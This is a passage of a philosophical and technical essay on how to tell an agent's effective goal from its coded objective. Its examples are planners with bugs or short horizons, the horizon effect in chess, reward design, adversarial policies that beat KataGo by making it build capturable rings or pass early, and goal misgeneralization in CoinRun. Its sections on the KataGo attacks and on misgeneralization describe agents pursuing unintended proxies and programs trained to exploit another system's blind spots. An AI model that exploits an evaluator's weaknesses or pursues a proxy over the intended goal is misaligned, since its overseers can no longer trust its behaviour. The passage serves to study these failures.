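In *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, Dewhurst (2020) agrees that design errors are people's mistakes rather than the machine's, and argues that physical faults are not computational errors either. His example is an AND-gate, a component that should put out a high voltage only if both of its inputs are high. Suppose that each input is either 0 or 5 volts and that the gate responds when their sum exceeds 7. If wear lowers that threshold to 3, one high input is enough and the gate has become an OR-gate. Dewhurst accepts that the component is faulty. But he says that computing is just responding to inputs according to the rule embodied in a system's physical structure, and the gate still does that. Its structure has changed, so it correctly computes something else. A fault that stopped the gate responding at all would stop it computing, so that would not be a miscomputation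 either.

An obvious objection is that when a gate built for AND computes OR, people would call that a miscomputation. Dewhurst doesn't mind the word in casual use, and he allows that Tucker's mismatch between proper and actual function explains what people usually mean by it. But he wants to reserve "computation" for the actual function, and suspects that Tucker might agree. Their remaining disagreement is mainly about the word. Both would say that the robot computes a minimum, that its designer wanted a maximum, and that its circuits have no fault.

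Some philosophers hold that computation essentially involves meaning. Dewhurst rejects that view but concedes that it might leave room for miscomputation in the form of false representation. Suppose the robot's planner stores its choice under the label "best action" and other parts of the program rely on that label. If the stored item means that this action is the best one, it is false, and the robot has made a mistake of its own. We can't tell from the label alone whether the item means that or only "the action to carry out next".

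An agent's effective goal and its actual function both concern what it does and would do, while malfunction is judged against its proper function. This distinction matters for anyone who defines goals by function, as Chandler did with the fungus's desire to kill its worm. The planner's proper function is to keep parcels dry, so without the distinction, the robot seems to have the goal of dry parcels and to fail each time it goes to the pond. It would then be failing with great skill, and a better world model would make it better at failing. The goal of low U explains this skill, while the designer's purpose explains why she will want to send the robot back for repair.

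### What counts as a breakdown

Tucker and Dewhurst both assume that a machine's physical organization settles what it actually computes. Saul Kripke denied this in a few pages on machines, part of a larger argument about meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) recounts it, the larger argument begins with someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. She adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she had always meant a different function, "quus", which matches addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Everything she had done before this fits both functions. The sceptic doesn't believe his own suggestion, but he asks which fact about her makes it false.

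One possible answer is that she was disposed to say 125 all along. *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge* (Guardo, 2023) gives the general form of this answer: someone means addition by "+" if and only if, for any two numbers, she would give their sum if asked in certain specified conditions. The same definition seems well suited to machines. A planner computes the maximum if and only if, for any list of scores, it would in the specified conditions return the action with the highest score.

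But physical machines break down, and someone has to decide which of their responses to discount as malfunctions. Suppose a working planner looks for the highest score and stores each score in eight bits of memory, usually as a whole number from −128 to 127. On many systems, a score of 130 wraps round to −126. The planner then chooses the best outcome as long as no score exceeds 127, but avoids any outcome that scores higher than that. The circuits' behavior fits two descriptions equally well. An engineer would say that the planner computes the maximum and has an overflow error. Someone else could say that it faultlessly computes a quus-like function, "highest score up to 127, with anything larger treated as very bad".

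*Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) explains Kripke's point that we can recognize a machine's breakdowns only by assuming that it computes a certain function. But to infer the function from the machine's behaviour, we first have to exclude the breakdowns, which requires already knowing the function. The argument can also be applied to the misdirected robot, since its programmer might insist that the planner computes the maximum but breaks down every time.

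Simon Blackburn defended dispositions against the objection that nobody has a disposition to add numbers too large to grasp. He argued that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though nobody could get it there intact, so a disposition can extend to cases that will never arise. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without any change in its physical nature, whereas a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. Her answers with such a brain wouldn't show what she is disposed to do now, just as playing brilliant chess with it wouldn't make her a potential world champion now. Adding memory to the robot raises the same difficulty. With sixteen bits per score it would handle 130 correctly, but it would be a different machine, and the engineer who fitted the memory would have decided in advance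 which function it should go on computing.

Jared Warren (2020) tried to rule out errors by specifying normal conditions. He proposed that someone means addition if she stably gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of situations where nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, interferes with her general functioning. For a machine, the equivalent conditions could be a steady power supply and a cool processor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that, even when she is sober and rested, she might mean a quus-like function and be making a mistake whenever she gives the sum. To exclude this, the normal conditions would have to mention what she means, which is what the proposal was supposed to explain. The robot's overflow happens with the power steady and the processor cool, so Warren's kind of condition would not distinguish the engineer's description from the other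 one.

David Lewis thought that some functions are better candidates than others for what someone means. Quaddition requires doing one thing in some cases and something else in the rest, so in his view it is "worse by a disjunction" and a less eligible meaning. Boghossian doubted that any one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Others have objected that people know what they mean without comparing the simplicity of hypotheses. This second objection hardly applies to a robot, since nobody supposes that a robot knows effortlessly what its planner computes.

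Guardo thinks the dispositional approach has a more basic problem. On his reading, the sceptic can challenge a speaker's answer to 68 + 57 even if she has done that sum before, so the difficulty isn't limited to new cases. He argues that if her dispositions have no qualification about time, they lack the structure to meet this challenge, and if they do have one, the account begs the question.

Kripke's argument is less of a problem for claims about effective goals than for claims about meaning, because a claim about what an agent would do has to specify the circumstances anyway, as the packed glass showed. The robot with the overflow goes for the best outcome when no score exceeds 127, and avoids outcomes that score higher. An observer can rely on that description without deciding what to call a breakdown. A programmer who says that his misdirected planner seeks the maximum and always breaks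 down can predict its actions only by adding that every breakdown produces the lowest-scoring action, which makes his description a longer version of "it seeks the minimum". The requirement that a goal be much shorter than a list of behaviour plays a similar role to Lewis's preference for natural functions, although it doesn't help choose between two descriptions that are about equally short.

The argument does rule out deriving what the robot should do from its physical dispositions alone. Nothing in the robot's circuits makes 130 a score it ought to have handled. People usually get the standard for an artifact from somewhere else.

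### Quarters in Panama

Dennett uses a soft-drink machine to show where the standard for a mistake comes from. The machine, built in the United States, contains a device for recognizing quarters, which he calls a "two-bitser", after the American slang for 25 cents. When a quarter drops in, the device enters a certain physical state and accepts the coin. It mistakenly enters the same state for some worthless metal discs. But only the purposes of the people who build, own and use the device make it a quarter detector that sometimes errs rather than a quarter-or-disc detector that doesn't.

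Now someone ships the device to Panama. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 were made from the same metal stock as US quarters, and a standard vending machine can't distinguish the two. The device, unchanged inside, accepts balboas just as it accepted quarters, but in Panama the balboas are the right coins and a US quarter is a slug. According to Dennett, if the local drinks company chose the device because it could recognize balboas, then it is correct the first time it accepts one. If the device got to Panama by accident, accepting a balboa means nothing until somebody notices that the device is useful and starts using it.

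The misdirected robot could acquire a new function in the same way. Suppose a packaging company buys it to test how parcels fare in the worst delivery conditions. A planner that reliably finds the worst action is now what the owner needs. Two owners with opposite purposes could share the robot, and Tucker allows that a device may miscompute by one set of norms and not by another. Dewhurst makes a similar point about computer viruses, which the infected machine's owner regards as faults but whoever wrote them regards as working very well.

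Fodor and Dennett agree on this for machines but disagree about people. Fodor dismissed the vending machine as irrelevant because artifacts get whatever meaning they have from us, whereas a person's thoughts have meaning independently of any interpreter. Dennett rejects this distinction and applies the same rules of interpretation to people. Kripke's sceptic challenges Fodor's position. An engineer can say that her purposes make the wrapped score an error, but this settles the matter only if something else determines what her purposes are. The sceptic can ask what makes it true that she intended the maximum and not some quus-like variant of it.

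A change of owner can thus turn the robot's fault into a virtue, but it doesn't change the robot's effective goal. Given the same forecast and map, the robot will drive into the pond for either owner.

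## A planner that looks too few steps ahead

The misdirected robot fell short of its coded objective because of a bug. An agent whose program has no bugs can also fall short, if finding the best action takes more computation than it has available.

Suppose an agent moves for ten steps, and its coded objective is the total number of coins it collects. It starts on a steady path, where it collects 1 coin per step. At any step it can switch to a late path, where it collects nothing for three steps and then 5 coins per step. The agent collects 10 coins if it stays on the steady path and 7 × 5 = 35 if it takes the late path from the start.

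To save computation, the planner adds up coins over only the next few steps. It takes the first step of the route with the highest sum, then plans again from its new position.

| Steps the planner looks ahead | Coins it counts on the steady path | Coins it counts on the late path | Coins after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 35 |
| 10 | 10 | 35 | 35 |

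Replanning after each step doesn't help the two-step planner, because the comparison is always 2 coins against 0. It stays on the steady path to the end. The four-step planner takes the late path immediately. After one step on that path, it finds 10 coins ahead and at most 4 if it goes back, so it continues.

### Losing the queen and the pawn

A chess program usually can't search to the end of the game, so it looks a limited number of half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) and scores the positions it reaches with a static evaluation, a formula that mostly counts pieces. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, described what he called the Horizon Effect, in which this evaluation interacts with the rules for ending the search to produce unpredictable errors.

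Suppose a chess program looks three half-moves ahead and counts a queen as 9 points and a pawn as 1. Its queen is trapped and will be captured whatever it plays. If it makes a quiet move, the opponent takes the queen on the second half-move, for a score of −9. If it pushes a pawn to give check, the enemy king takes the pawn, the program makes another move, and the search stops with the queen still on the board, for a score of −1. So the program gives up the pawn. The opponent then takes the queen anyway, and the program has lost 10 points instead of 9.

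Looking one half-move further would save the pawn, because the search would then include the capture of the queen. But if the program had two pawns to sacrifice this way, a search of four half-moves would find a line that seems to lose only 2 points, and the program would need to look six half-moves ahead to see that it loses the queen. Lecture notes from UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* describe a program that gives up pawn after pawn to save a knight, until the lost pawns are worth more than the knight, and then loses the knight too. This used to be an easy way to beat computers. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis, in which any human player can see that a white bishop is doomed. The Chessprogramming Wiki quotes Tony Marsland, who in 1992 still called the effect an unresolved defect of chess programs.

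The coin planner only misses a gain, but the chess program sacrifices material to push a loss beyond the moves it searches. If a knight guarded the square where the pawn gives check, the search would find another delaying move if there was one. The delaying tactic therefore passes the kind of test that the early queen move failed, so there is a real case for saying that the program's goal is to have as many pieces as possible three half-moves from now.

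### Another goal, or too little foresight

Similarly, one can say that the coin planner pursues the ten-step total badly, or that it pursues coins in the next two steps very well.

The short-term description predicts the planner's behavior well. Suppose someone adds a one-way path that pays 3 coins a step for two steps and nothing afterwards. The two-step planner takes it, since 6 is more than 2, and finishes with 6 coins instead of 10. Its world model may predict every coin on the late path correctly, but the planner never queries the model beyond the second step. If a person knew about those coins and walked past them every time, we would probably conclude that she didn't care about them.

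Edmonds, in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, describes human chess players in much the same way. Early in a game they can't work out which moves lead to a win, so they go by indicators such as the number of pieces they have and the central squares they control. He says that maximizing these indicators becomes the players' "effective goals", meaning goals that their plans and actions can be traced to. But a player trades one indicator against another differently from position to position, and perhaps even in the same position on another day. Edmonds takes this as a sign that the trade-off results from the player's decision-making rather than motivating it. Players also drop the indicators as soon as they see a forced win, and will give up a queen for checkmate. A program that scores checkmate above any number of pieces does the same when the mate is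 within its search. Both players and programs seem to use pieces as a stand-in for winning when the end of the game is too far off.

The coin planner has no such stand-in, so separating the two descriptions requires a different test. Suppose a second program's coded objective counts only the coins of the next two steps. As long as both planners look two steps ahead, they make the same choices in every world. If both get enough computation to look ten steps ahead, the original takes the late path. The second now foresees the later coins but gives them no weight, so it stays where it is. This suggests that an agent lacks competence if more computation would lead it to the outcome in question, and has another goal if it would still go elsewhere.

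Programs can realistically have short-term objectives. In reinforcement learning, designers usually multiply each reward by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.5, the steady path is worth about 2.0 and the late path about 1.2, so an agent with this objective stays on the steady path even if it compares all ten steps. The chess program keeps its pawn once it searches far enough, so its objective is not short-term. A human player who knows that her queen is lost but still gives up a pawn to keep it for one more move must want something else, such as a chance for her opponent to overlook the capture.

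This test is difficult to apply because more computation can change either the agent's circumstances or the agent itself. Some planners search deeper until a clock runs out. If such a planner takes the late path whenever it has a little more time, this is one of its dispositions, and it makes sense to say that its effective goal is the ten-step total and that it pursues this goal badly when short of time. But if the two-step limit is a constant in the program, someone has to edit it, which is like fitting the robot with more memory, a change that made it a different machine. For a planner with this fixed limit, "coins in the next two steps" is the better account of its effective goal as it stands. An engineer can tell from the ten-step total in its code what it would pursue after the edit.

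An agent's effective goal can depend on whether a clock or a constant in the code limits how many steps it looks ahead. The two planners would act differently if they had more time, and effective goals are supposed to capture differences of this kind. The distinction also matters for repairs, because faster hardware will fix the planner with the clock but not the one with the constant.

### When looking further makes things worse

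The test also assumes that more computation brings an agent closer to its goal, which isn't always true. Suppose the late path is replaced by a one-way path that gives nothing for three steps, 5 coins on the fourth and nothing after that. The two-step planner ignores it and collects 10 coins. The four-step planner compares 5 coins on the path with 4 for staying out, takes the path, and ends up with 5. A six-step planner compares 5 coins with 6 and stays out. Someone who saw the planner's total halve when its foresight doubled from two steps to four might well conclude that it had never been after coins.

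This planner fails because of where its horizon happens to fall. In two-player games, deeper search can make a program's choices worse over a long range of depths. The standard procedure, minimax, scores the positions at the search horizon and works backwards, assuming that each player will choose their own best move. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that for an infinite class of game trees, and for almost every pattern of errors in the scores, minimax choices become more and more random as the search gets deeper, unless it reaches the end of the game. This happens because deeper search makes it more likely that all the available moves receive the same value, so the program has to pick one at random. The proof assumes that the errors in different positions are independent.

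Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found the same thing in a game that Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. Each square of a board holds a 1 or a 0 at random. The players take turns cutting the board in half and throwing one half away, until a single square is left. If it holds a 1, whoever moved last wins, and otherwise the opponent wins. A natural way to score a position is to count its 1s. Nau calculated how often a program using this score would choose correctly when one of its two moves wins and the other loses. He then simulated an "incremental" version with the same rules, in which he set up the board so that neighbouring positions tend to be about equally strong. These are the results with 14 moves left to play:

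| Search depth | Correct choices in Pearl's game | Correct choices in the incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 54.2% | 97.3% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

At depth 12, the program playing Pearl's game does no better than choosing moves at random. Searching one half-move deeper lets it play perfectly, because it can then determine who wins. Counting 1s becomes much more accurate as the end approaches, so inaccurate scoring late in the game doesn't explain the decline. Nau suspected that chess avoids this problem because it resembles the incremental game, where a strong position usually leads to other strong positions. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested a different explanation by running one program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made play worse when the function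 recognized wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it also recognized wins higher up.

Later work suggested that the effect is not limited to artificial games. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) reports situations where it occurs in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a single-player sliding-tile puzzle. According to *Thinking Too Much*, it is a practical problem for pathfinding programs, which resemble the coin planner more than chess programs do.

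More search can also lead to worse decisions in Monte-Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. The method repeatedly tries lines of play and judges each move by its average result. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) ran it on artificial games with search budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations. In games where every inferior move by the winning side throws away the win, more search led to worse decisions at every setting they tried. They also proved that, if the search explores widely enough, this can happen even when the program evaluates every position perfectly. Far enough down the tree, the good move and the bad move lead to about the same proportion of won positions, so their average results barely differ. The problem almost vanished in games where only half of the alternatives threw away the win, and they did not establish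 that it occurs in full-scale real games.

So a drop in performance after an upgrade doesn't show that an agent has some other goal. What the agent would do with enough computation to cover the whole problem is better evidence, and by that standard the program playing Pearl's game is trying to win. Until it can search that far, its accuracy drifts towards 50%, as it would if the program were guessing. A program trying to lose would pick the losing move every time once it could identify it. Still, systematic errors don't prove that an agent has another goal, since the horizon effect produces the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

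Covering the whole problem may take far more computation than any machine could have. For example, a program that searches chess to the end would find the right move, but Russell and Subramanian say in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that it might take 10^50 times too long. A claim about what a chess program would do with that much computation has the same weakness as a claim about what a person would answer with a brain the size of the universe.

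### The best program for a limited machine

Russell and Subramanian propose a standard that any machine can meet. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, but computing that action takes time, and by the time the agent has found it the moment may have passed. They therefore compare programs instead of actions. A program is *bounded-optimal* for a machine M and a set of environments **E** if it is

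l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all programs l that M can run.

Here V is the expected utility of everything that happens when M runs the program, including the effects of any delay.

In one example of how time matters, three decision procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The slowest procedure makes the best decisions but finishes before the deadline only 30% of the time, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the five-second procedure alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a program that computes for less time can do better.

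In this framework, the utility function belongs to whoever is judging the agent. Russell and Subramanian say that some designs may represent it explicitly but that none has to. Putting it into a limited agent's planner can be a mistake. Suppose the coin agent's machine can look only two steps ahead. If its coded objective is total coins, the agent collects 10. If the programmer adds a bonus of 2 points for each step on the late path, the planner scores that path 4 and the other 2, so the agent takes the late path and collects 35 coins. It collects more even though its coded objective is no longer the one it is judged by. This bonus works only because the programmer already knew which path was better.

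Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, looked for bonuses that don't depend on knowing the answer. They simulated a bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of one of the corridors, and when the bird eats it another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird's coded reward could differ from this. It was a weighted sum of two terms, one for having just eaten and one for doing something it hadn't done recently:

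R = β_E × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The researchers searched for the weights that led the bird to eat the most worms, then compared the tuned bird with one rewarded only for eating.

In the first experiment, the bird could see the worm but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, from 0 to 9. When the worm was out of range, a bird rewarded only for eating had no reason to prefer any action and moved at random. The tuned reward made it search systematically. With no lookahead, both birds moved at random, and with eight steps or more the eating reward was optimal. Between those depths, the tuned reward helped a great deal. At some depths, a bird with the tuned reward did at least as well as a bird with the eating reward and two more steps of lookahead.

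In the second experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it couldn't see the worm before reaching it and couldn't remember which corridors it had already found empty.

| Bird | Worms per step | Steps per worm, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 0.0000086 | 116,000 |
| Random movement | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Tuned reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Able to remember where it has looked | 0.1153 | 9 |

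The bird whose coded objective matched the designer's did about 700 times worse than one that moved at random. The tuned bird had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on novelty. It got about two-thirds as many worms as a bird that could remember where it had looked since its last meal but still couldn't see a worm from a distance.

In another experiment, the grid had a dark room in the middle, where the bird couldn't tell two positions apart. When rewarded only for eating, the bird kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its faulty world model assigned some probability to emerging on the other. Adding a penalty for being in places the model predicted badly made the bird take the longer route around the room and raised its intake from 0.0138 to 0.0895 worms per step. That reward also worked well in a different world, where a fan blew the bird away from its food. These worlds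 are tiny, and the researchers designed most of them. They found the reward weights by simulating many birds and counting the worms eaten. A follow-up paper, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010), presents a way to adjust the reward while the agent is running.

The effective goal of the tuned bird from the second experiment is mainly novelty. Repeating an action after ten steps earns the bird 0.89, about six times what it gets for eating. If someone added a large empty wing to the grid, where no worm ever appears, the bird would probably spend a lot of its time there, because the wing offers plenty of actions it hasn't taken for much longer than ten steps. Seeking novelty leads the bird to worms when there is little to explore except places where worms appear. Chandler's account, on which a goal depends on what a trait is for, instead supports the view that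 the bird is after worms, since the researchers chose its reward because it finds so many.

More computation would not necessarily bring this bird closer to the designer's goal either. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward different from the designer's, and in their first experiment they retuned the weights for each planning depth. A designer who gives the bird better eyesight or a longer memory should therefore reconsider its reward too. A weight on novelty that made up for the old limits could keep the bird exploring the corridors when it could fly straight to the worm.

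## A Go program with a learned evaluation, and a player trained on a reward it never reads

Newer game programs learn from millions of games how to score unfinished positions, rather than using a formula that mostly counts pieces, so their choices depend on a component that nobody wrote by hand. Learning can also separate an agent more completely from its coded objective. For example, the maze agent that heads for red things can run without its reward function after training.

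### How KataGo picks a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. At the end, each player scores the area they occupy or surround, and White gets a few extra points for moving second. The higher score wins. A short program can score a finished game exactly.

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives its objective. If x is the final margin in points, the utility is

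U(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second is a smaller bonus for the margin, where b is the width of the board and c was 0.5 at first and later 0.4. The bonus always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so any win beats any loss. The value x₀ is the margin that KataGo's neural network predicts at the start of each search. With c at 0.5 on a full-sized board, a 20-point win is worth about 1.26 if the network predicted an even game, and exactly 1 if it predicted a 20-point win. So even the coded objective depends on a learned prediction, although that prediction never changes which of two final margins is better.

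The network has two main outputs. One estimates the chance of winning from a position, and the other suggests promising moves. Wu trained both on games KataGo played against itself, the first to predict who won and the second to predict which moves the search would favour.

The search is a form of Monte-Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, and at each of KataGo's turns it follows the move c with the highest value of

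V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average utility of all the positions the search has examined after move c, and P(c) is the weight the network gives to c. N(c) is the number of times the search has tried c, and N is the total for all moves from the same position. The second term steers the search towards moves with a high P(c) that it has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search favours moves with low values for KataGo. After the search, KataGo usually plays the move it examined most.

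*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains that KataGo's search uses the actual result when it reaches the end of a game and the network's estimate everywhere else. If we ignore the bonus for the margin, a 99% chance of winning is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If the search has examined 100 positions after some move, and 99 are unfinished positions that the network scores at 0.98 while one is a finished game that KataGo lost, the average is still 0.96. If the next 100 tries all end in that same loss, the average drops to about −0.02. KataGo therefore maximizes an average of estimates, which the exact scoring rule corrects only where the search reaches the end of a game.

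### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, which they call an adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's weights. It played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

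The adversary that resulted gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. These are its results against the strongest KataGo network of the time:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Searching more positions helps KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

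The adversary is weak enough at Go that human amateurs beat it, and training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from its games and, without any help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

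In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where this attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after more training against the improved networks, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against a version searching 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own defence, after it had been running for longer. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, because a convolutional network processes the board by combining small patches and might therefore misjudge large groups.

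| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
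| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The separately trained adversary in the fourth row won only 4% of games when its opponent searched 4,096 positions, so the nine rounds helped somewhat. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, but each defended program lost to a newly trained one. Humans find the various rings about equally easy to handle. The researchers suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, since a program that plays only itself may never see the positions that would correct its mistake. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so later versions may be harder to beat.

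### Picking the most overrated plan

An agent that chooses by estimates tends to choose things it has overestimated, even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose a planner compares ten plans that are all worth 0, and its estimate of each has an error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average. But the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, and the highest of the ten errors averages

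∫ x × 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, Φ(x) is the chance that a single error is below x, and the integral runs over all x. The chosen plan therefore looks about 1.54 units better than it is. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It gets worse with more options: the excess is about 0.56 for two plans, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

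In this example the planner loses nothing, because every plan was equally good. The curse leads to worse choices when some estimates are less reliable than others. If we add an eleventh plan that is worth 1 and that the planner judges without error, at least one of the other ten will look better about 82% of the time, and the planner will then pick a plan worth 0. The standard remedy is to move each estimate towards the average of all plans, moving the less reliable ones further, but this requires knowing which ones those are.

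KataGo's averaging gives it some protection. If the errors in 100 positions are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the excess for ten moves falls from 1.54 to 0.15. But averaging doesn't cancel errors that the positions share. A ring of stones stays on the board through most continuations, so if the network misjudges the ring in one position, it probably misjudges it in the others too.

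The curse alone doesn't account for the losses, since KataGo wins nearly all its games against opponents that haven't studied it. The adversary's training adds a second search, which in effect looks through the positions KataGo will play into for the ones KataGo overrates most.

### Whether KataGo is trying to win

KataGo ranks every loss below every win, yet it builds the ring that loses the game. One could conclude that its goal is to reach positions its network scores highly, rather than to win. This description fits all its games, including the ones it loses.

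Wang and colleagues found that during those losses, KataGo's network usually predicted a chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the prediction often collapsed only one move before the capture. We would expect this from a player who wants to win but has misjudged the position. When the search reaches the end of a game, KataGo uses the real result instead of the estimate, and it loses less often as it searches more. If it could search every line to the end, its evaluations would depend only on the scoring rule and not on the network's estimates.

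That much computation is far out of reach. But unlike the coin planner with the fixed two-step limit, KataGo estimates the result of the whole game, and it acts on better information about that result whenever its search finds any. The short description "It tries to win, but thinks large rings of stones are safe" predicts both its ordinary games and its losses, and an opponent can use it without a copy of the network. To predict anything from "It seeks positions that its network scores highly," someone has to run the network.

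In an earlier attack, it is harder to tell whether KataGo had a different goal or a false belief. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat a version of KataGo playing without search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, so the adversary passed too and won on points. Under the rules KataGo used, a few hopeless enemy stones left inside a player's territory stop that territory from counting. Human players would agree that such stones are dead and remove them before scoring, and KataGo would then have won. So one might suspect that KataGo was instead pursuing victory under human rules.

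Wang and colleagues reject this explanation. They had switched off KataGo's optional features for playing by human conventions, and every set of rules used in its training scored the board automatically. In 247 of 250 sampled games, KataGo passed and lost. After its last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by about 86 points.

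KataGo's behavior with search is better evidence. When it searched 32 or more positions per move, the trick no longer worked. Two passes end the game, so even a short search can reach the final position and score it by the coded rule. A player who wanted to win under human rules would have kept passing, since looking ahead would only confirm that the stones were dead.

This evidence is about KataGo with its search switched on. Without search, KataGo plays directly from the network's move suggestions, which the scoring rule influenced during training, but it never runs the rule itself. Switching on the search therefore adds computation and also restores KataGo's coded objective, so the improvement doesn't settle what the network was pursuing by itself.

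### A player that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues used it to study a network that chooses every action without search, much like KataGo with its search turned off. The reward was 10 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else. The network saw only the screen's pixels. It trained on many different generated levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

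The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped over the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

They also trained agents with the coin moved in some levels. Moving it in just 2% of training levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and moving it more often helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the original experiment and got the same result. But when they spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

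A little variety in training isn't always enough to teach the intended goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a mouse learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a small region around that corner during training, the mouse still went to the corner in the test, even though going there had no longer always led to the cheese in training. The region had to be quite large before the mouse reliably looked for the cheese.

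To rule out mere incompetence, Langosco and colleagues speak of goal misgeneralization only if the agent gets a low reward in the new setting and its path τ also satisfies

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The left side is the probability of the path if it came from an agent pursuing one of many possible rewards, and the right side is its probability if it came from a policy with no particular aim. In a grid world small enough to calculate both, starting from even odds, the probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for an agent that went to the goal's old location and about 7% for one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger worlds. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition also never specifies how low a reward has to be to count as low.

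### The number that looked like a goal

The CoinRun agent was trained with two learned components: an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps train the actor. The critic looked more like a stored goal than anything in the agent's behaviour did, but the actor doesn't use it after training.

Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different parts of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. From these estimates, one might reasonably conclude that the agent's goal was to reach the wall at the end of the level.

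To check, the researchers made the wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values when the agent was still touching the wall, just before it reached the far side. An agent pursuing those high values would have stopped there or come back. The actor reached the wall 114 times and went through every time. The reward function counted coins, the critic's estimates favoured the wall, and the actor ran right. The critic's estimates meet most of Dennett's conditions for explicit representation, but nothing uses them to choose a move during play.

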